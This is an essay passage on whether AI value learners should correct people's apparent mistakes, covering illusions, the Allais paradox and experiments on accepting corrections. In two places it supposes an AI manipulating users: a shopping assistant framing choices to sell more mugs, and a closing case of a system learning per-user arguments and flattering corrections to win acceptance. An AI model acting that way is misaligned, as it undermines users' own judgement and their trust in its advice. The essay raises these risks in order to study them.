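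The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a two-step method for ranking a person's options, which Thoma (2020) defends in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. Analysts first discard only the choices that they can clearly identify as mistakes, and treat the rest as choices that "merit deference". They then rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choices conflict, the two options stay unranked.

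Under Bernheim's test, which Fumagalli quotes, a choice is a mistake if it rests on a description of the options that is inconsistent with the information available to the person, and the person would choose something else without that misdescription. This approach is attractive because it requires a specific reason for overriding a choice. But, as Bernheim admits, it gives few answers about people who are inconsistent on almost everything.

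When everyone shares an illusion, only the first step can correct for it. If customers always choose the finned line over the plain one, the second step will rank the finned line higher, because a shared mistake produces the same choices as a firm preference. The ranking changes only if somebody measures the lines and discards the choices based on a false belief. Even then, a customer with no ruler and no label arguably has no information that conflicts with what she sees, so her choice would stand under a strict reading of Bernheim's test. Thoma describes the method more loosely, as one that can set aside a choice based on a relevant false belief.

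Another way to identify mistakes is to ask what the person would acknowledge as one. The answer depends on how much the imagined person differs from the real one. Thoma points out that someone who already knew everything in print might have no desire to read, but this is no guide to whether they want to read now. An AI that served this all-knowing version of a user might cancel their library card even if the actual user still wanted to read. She therefore suggests starting from people's present goals and correcting only their reasoning about how to achieve them. Asking what a user would choose if they knew that the finned line was 90 cm long meets this condition, but asking what they would choose if they knew everything may not.

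### Replacing preferences as the target

All of these approaches still aim to give people what they prefer, in some sense. Gabriel compares this target with several others, including a person's instructions, intentions, interests and values. He sees advantages in informed preferences, but points out that designers would have to correct the choices they observe, so they could not identify these preferences from the data alone. Informed preferences can also be harmful, since a clear-headed and well-informed person can want to hurt somebody.

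Aiming at people's interests, such as health, security, education and friendship, would avoid some of these problems, and people disagree about interests less than one might expect. But an AI shouldn't help a user steal, even if stealing would be in the user's interest. Gabriel prefers aiming at moral principles, which can leave users free to direct the AI within limits. He thinks the main difficulty is finding principles that people with different moral beliefs would accept as fair.

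Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and may have no common scale for weighing those values. Learned rewards may suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to use one scale. They argue that for other tasks an AI should follow the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards.

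The line shop shows the appeal of this idea. A good shop assistant tells the customer how long the finned line really is, then sells her whichever line she asks for. This serves both the customer who wants length and the shopkeeper with the sign, and the assistant doesn't have to work out which of them is buying, as a purifier would.

But somebody still has to judge whether the AI has met the standard. If a standard requires accuracy, annotators may mistake a confident answer for an accurate one, as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study did. The people who negotiate the standards can also share an illusion. For example, they might all agree that a good answer is thorough and then measure thoroughness by length.

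Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, also prefer stated principles to observed behaviour. They argue that people are fairly good at defining rational rules but rather bad at following them. Savage's first choices, for example, broke rules he endorsed. But his case also shows the limits of the approach, because he could not tell from the rules alone which choice to change.

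### Five test cases

Once the customer has said that she wants the longest line, a ruler can show that she misjudged which one it is. Most of the positions support giving her the plain line or at least telling her its length. Even someone who takes reports at face value could let her measure both lines and then ask her again. A chatbot can likewise check the false belief that muscle turns into fat against evidence that doesn't depend on the user's opinion.

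In the cold-water experiment, most people chose the longer trial, which had a milder ending but more total pain when measured moment by moment. The choice was an error if the person wanted as little pain as possible, or believed that the longer trial involved less. But someone who knows the facts may still prefer a milder ending because they will have to live with the memory.

Asking people how happy they are with their lives wouldn't settle whether an experience or the memory of it matters more because, as Infante and colleagues note, the answers depend on what people are paying attention to at the time. For a medical procedure, the best judge may be the patient beforehand, if the doctor describes both the extra pain and its likely effect on the memory, since a patient asked only during the procedure would answer while in pain and one asked only afterwards would answer from memory.

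In a 1990 experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and then said whether they would sell it for each of those sums. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers, and no instrument can show which figure is right.

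Suppose one person gave both answers on different days. Bernheim and Rangel's method would rank the mug above any sum below $3.12 and below any sum above $7.12, and leave the sums in between undecided. A purifier would have to pick a figure. The person could look at both versions of the question together and settle on a price, but if they still had no firm view, there would be nothing to correct.

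An AI that controls how a choice is presented could exploit people's tendency to value a mug more when they already own it. Offered a choice between $5 and a mug, a typical student would take the money, but would refuse $5 for a mug they already had. A shopping assistant meant to sell mugs could therefore send them out on free trial. Whatever the mug is worth, there is a good case for stopping the assistant from choosing the presentation that sells more mugs.

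If annotators prefer familiar wording because they take it as a sign of accuracy, checking the facts would expose the error. Otherwise the preference is a matter of taste, and a developer who removed it would be replacing the annotators' taste with the developer's.

An annotator who picks the more familiar of two story openings has not asked for a model that begins nearly every story with it. Readers could decide whether they want such a model by comparing varied and repetitive collections of stories. If they preferred variety, developers could change the training to preserve it without treating any individual rating as a mistake.

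A customer buys a jacket because it makes him look taller, knowing that his height hasn't changed. A learner that corrected for the illusion would recommend a worse jacket. Thoma similarly argues that a restaurant's decor may really improve the meal and so is part of what the customer is choosing.

A customer who chooses a jacket to look taller would be mistaken only if it didn't make him look taller to other people. To advise him well, a value learner would need an accurate model of how onlookers misjudge his height. Using the same trick to make a bottle look fuller would work against a buyer who hadn't asked for it. The person who wants the illusion and the person it deceives may have different interests, and a system that learned only from the first person would miss this.

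### The cost of a wrong correction

The positions mostly agree when there is an independent standard of truth, such as a ruler, and the person has said what they want. Without such a standard, much depends on what the person would endorse, and Joe endorses different things in the cafeteria and in front of the mirror. The decision may then depend on how much harm a mistaken correction would do.

Suppose 100 customers have chosen the finned 90 cm line, which looks 108 cm long, and the learner is considering whether to give them all the plain 100 cm line instead. Those who want length would gain 10 cm, and those who want a line that looks long would lose 8 cm of apparent length. If a centimetre is worth the same to everyone and a share p of them want length, the switch does more good than harm when

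10p > 8(1 − p),

or when p is above 44%. If 80 of the customers want length, they gain 800 cm in total and the other 20 lose 160 cm.

A label showing the true length would do better. The 80 could switch to the plain line and the 20 could keep the finned one, so nobody would lose anything. Overriding people has an advantage over informing them only if they can't or won't use the information, as with the unconscious patient. The calculation also leaves out autonomy, and Thoma points out that most interventions interfere with it at least slightly.

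Informing people is harder when there is no fact to put on a label. The developer could still show them both wordings of a question, or both kinds of story collection, and let them choose. If the developer decides for them, mistakes may be hard to detect. Customers who receive only plain lines cannot show that they wanted fins, so the learner's later data will seem to confirm the correction.

Developers can limit the damage by keeping the original ratings, so that someone who disagrees with the correction can undo it. This would also partly address Conitzer and colleagues' worry about inconvenient feedback, if people outside the company could see the ratings too.

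## Studies of whether people accept correction

If developers keep the original ratings, people can object to a correction afterwards. Developers could also ask people before making a correction, and would have to if only acknowledged errors justify one. Economists have tried asking people about their choices between gambles. They look for choices that together break a rule of rational choice, point out the conflict, and ask the person whether they want to change any of their choices.

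### Arguing for the rule

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran an early test in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), using gambles like those in the Allais paradox. People usually choose the safer gamble in the first pair and the riskier one in the second. The case against these choices is easiest to see if the prize depends on which of 100 numbered tickets comes out of a drum.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
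|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First choice, riskier | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Second choice, safer | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Second choice, riskier | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble a person takes. Without that column the two choices are identical, so someone who takes the safer gamble in one should take it in the other. This argument relies on the sure-thing principle, under which outcomes that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Savage changed his answer after laying out the gambles in this way. Weber, in *Effects of Losses and Event Splitting on the Allais Paradox*, likewise treats the usual reversal as a departure from how people ought to choose.

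The opposing argument is that the last column does matter. Someone who takes the riskier gamble in the first choice and draws ticket 1 has given up a guaranteed $500,000, and may reasonably want to avoid that regret. In the second choice they would probably have won nothing anyway.

Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people an argument against the choices they had just made, then let them choose again. Breaking the rule was still the most common pattern, though the sample was small and no money was at stake. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes a second experiment in which participants read arguments for both sides before choosing. The participants rated the argument against the rule as more convincing, but most of them followed the rule in the Allais problem.

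Researchers in Germany later repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real prizes. Sixty people broke the rule at the start, and 32 of them followed it after reading the argument for it. But 33 of the 87 who had followed the rule broke it after reading the argument against it, so the number of rule-breakers only went from 60 to 61. If only the rule-breakers had read an argument, 19% of the group would have ended up breaking the rule, compared with 63% if only the rule-followers had read one.

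### Asking people which rules they want

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, to consider six rules before they saw any gambles. One was transitivity, under which someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C. Participants could have a rule determine their choice or choose for themselves, and their pay could depend on the result. They also saw a reversed version of each rule, such as one under which that person should pick C over A. They accepted the sensible rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time.

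Participants then chose between gambles that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules when choosing between them. Participants who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not accepted it, which is not a clear difference. When someone's choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they saw the rule and the choices together on one screen. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.

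The table shows what people did about each conflict. Independence is a more general form of the sure-thing principle. The last two rows come from a follow-up with 500 people online. The percentages don't add up to 100 because some people changed both, or changed their choices but still broke the rule.

| Rule in conflict with the choices | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
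|---|---|---|---|
| All six sensible rules | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| All six reversed rules | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| Independence | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Independence reversed | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Independence reversed, online | 41% | 22% | 31% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as people recognising that their choices had been mistakes. The results for the reversed rules support this. When people in the laboratory resolved a conflict by either changing their choices or dropping the rule, they kept a sensible rule nearly four times in five but a reversed rule only about one time in three. So they were to some extent judging the rules rather than deferring to whatever was on the screen.

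The online results are less encouraging because a quarter of participants accepted the reversed independence rule, and people changed their choices to fit it as often as they did to fit the real one. Nielsen and Rehbeck think online participants paid less attention and understood less.

Online participants with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the independence rule 36% of the time and dropped the rule 17% of the time. Those with above-average scores accepted the correction less often, changing their choices 27% of the time and dropping the rule 30% of the time. A developer who treated every accepted correction as proof of a mistake would therefore be relying heavily on people who may have just gone along with the rule.

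### Showing one decision in two formats

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 students at Cornell University to make imaginary investments for retirement, and showed them the same decision in several formats. For example, one screen might show a 50% chance followed by another 50% chance, and another screen might show the equivalent 25% chance. Students who had chosen differently on the two screens later saw them together. Without stating any rules, the researchers asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices, and let the students revise either choice, both or neither.

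The most detailed results come from 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They made their choices consistent in 46% of the conflicts they saw. When the researchers asked about pairs that were already consistent, students changed them only 1.9% of the time. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of the possible number. Circular preferences, like those about the three flats, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

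On average, students revised their choices towards riskier investments. According to a statistical model, this was because they made fewer random errors. The estimated variance of the errors fell by about 70%, with no clear change in how much students disliked risk.

When students who revised a choice gave their reasons, 46% said they had made a mistake the first time, and 38% said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for consistency. But if the questions changed what a student wanted, the original choice may have been right at the time.

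If reflection brings people closer to settled preferences, students' revised choices should match across the two sessions more often than their initial choices. The revised choices matched 72.2% of the time and the initial choices 68.1%, a small difference in the expected direction.

Reflection did not reduce violations of one rule, which students broke in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. The rule says that a later choice should not depend on whether the person turned down a safe investment to reach it. Breaking it resembles the regret argument for the Allais choices, in which a certain prize matters because the person gave it up. But a simple model in which giving up a safe option makes people bolder did not fit the data, since about as many students became more cautious.

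### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the rules the researchers chose. Slovic and Tversky's gambles tested independence, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's 47% is an average over six rules. One of the six requires only that a person who faces the same choice twice choose the same option. People changed their choices to fit that rule 79% of the time, but only 34% of the time for independence.

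How a rule is presented also affects whether people accept it. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that a rule can be seductive when people see its simple logic but no reason to break it. Slovic and Tversky gave participants such reasons to read, but Nielsen and Rehbeck did not. Their reversed rules did not supply these reasons, because an absurd rule is not an argument against a sensible one. Nielsen and Rehbeck let participants choose the rules themselves because they worried that an expert's explanation in earlier experiments might have embarrassed people into changing their answers.

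Some people may have left conflicts alone because they were tired. In one version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule. They accepted more rules, so they had more conflicts to resolve, and they left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. In the main laboratory experiment, people could also keep a conflict by doing nothing. In the online version, participants had to answer either way, but they still left 40% of independence conflicts unresolved, compared with 47% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

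Some students may have changed their answers to seem consistent. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their screens told students they had chosen one option in one question "but" a different one in another, which hinted at an error. Matching options also had the same letters in both formats. The 1.9% figure shows that students did not change their answers just because someone asked about them. It does not rule out pressure to be consistent, because a student who wanted to look consistent would also have left a consistent pair alone.

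### Instructions or intentions

There is less evidence on whether people want a machine to correct them. Horter and colleagues, whose method gives less weight to ratings that look biased, cite research from 2026 in which people sometimes preferred a machine to follow their intent rather than their literal words. This supports giving the plain line to a customer who asks for the longest one but mistakenly points to the finned one. It is less helpful for Joe's cake, because Joe has no single intention for the machine to follow.

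People can also want a machine to disobey an order without wanting it to overrule the person affected. In experiments, 2,150 people read about a doctor who orders a nurse to forcibly medicate a patient. They were more accepting of nurses who disobeyed the doctor to respect the patient's wishes than of nurses who obeyed, whether the nurse was a human or a robot. They also found forced medication less acceptable from a robot than from a human.

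### What acknowledgement can prove

A ruler shows that the finned line is 90 cm long whether or not the customer agrees. She may accept the measurement even though the line still looks longer to her. With the Allais gambles, the main evidence of a mistake is what the person says after thinking again. That is another report, and it can depend on how the question is worded or which argument the person has read.

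Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, distinguish between misunderstanding the options and pursuing the wrong objective. Evidence can show that someone misunderstood the options. But if a person understands them and picks the best one by their own standards, Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove the person should have wanted something else.

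Their experiments, with more than 4,000 people, included the common ratio effect, a close relative of the Allais pattern. People prefer a certain prize to a larger but risky one, then prefer the larger one when the chances of winning both shrink in the same proportion. Checks of whether people understood the gambles did not show that misunderstanding caused this pattern. But similar checks missed many clearly improvable choices in tasks without risk, so they do not rule out error here either.

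Asking people how confident they are in a choice does not reliably identify mistakes. Bernheim and colleagues found that people often reported low confidence because they did not know how a gamble would turn out, or because they liked both options about equally. A value learner that treated low confidence as a sign of error would correct many choices that people did not want to change.

Savage's own change of mind is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) defend his reasoning against the philosopher John Broome's criticism of arguments that assume people can reason their way to rationality. But even if Savage reasoned well, someone who understands his argument and keeps the usual choices may simply care more about regret than he did.

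Developers could make acknowledgement more informative by also testing the opposite correction, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with their reversed rules. If people accept a correction but reject its reverse, they are probably responding to its content. If they accept both about equally often, their agreement is weak evidence of which choice was the mistake. Developers could also ask again some weeks later, as Benjamin and colleagues did, to see whether people still want the change.

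These checks matter more if the system that proposes a correction also chooses the arguments for it. In the German experiment, arguments aimed at only one group would have left either 19% or 63% of people breaking the rule. A system trained to have its corrections accepted could learn which argument works on each user, and the user would then agree whichever way it argued. Since users also tend to like flattering answers, the system might learn to propose only corrections they would enjoy hearing.
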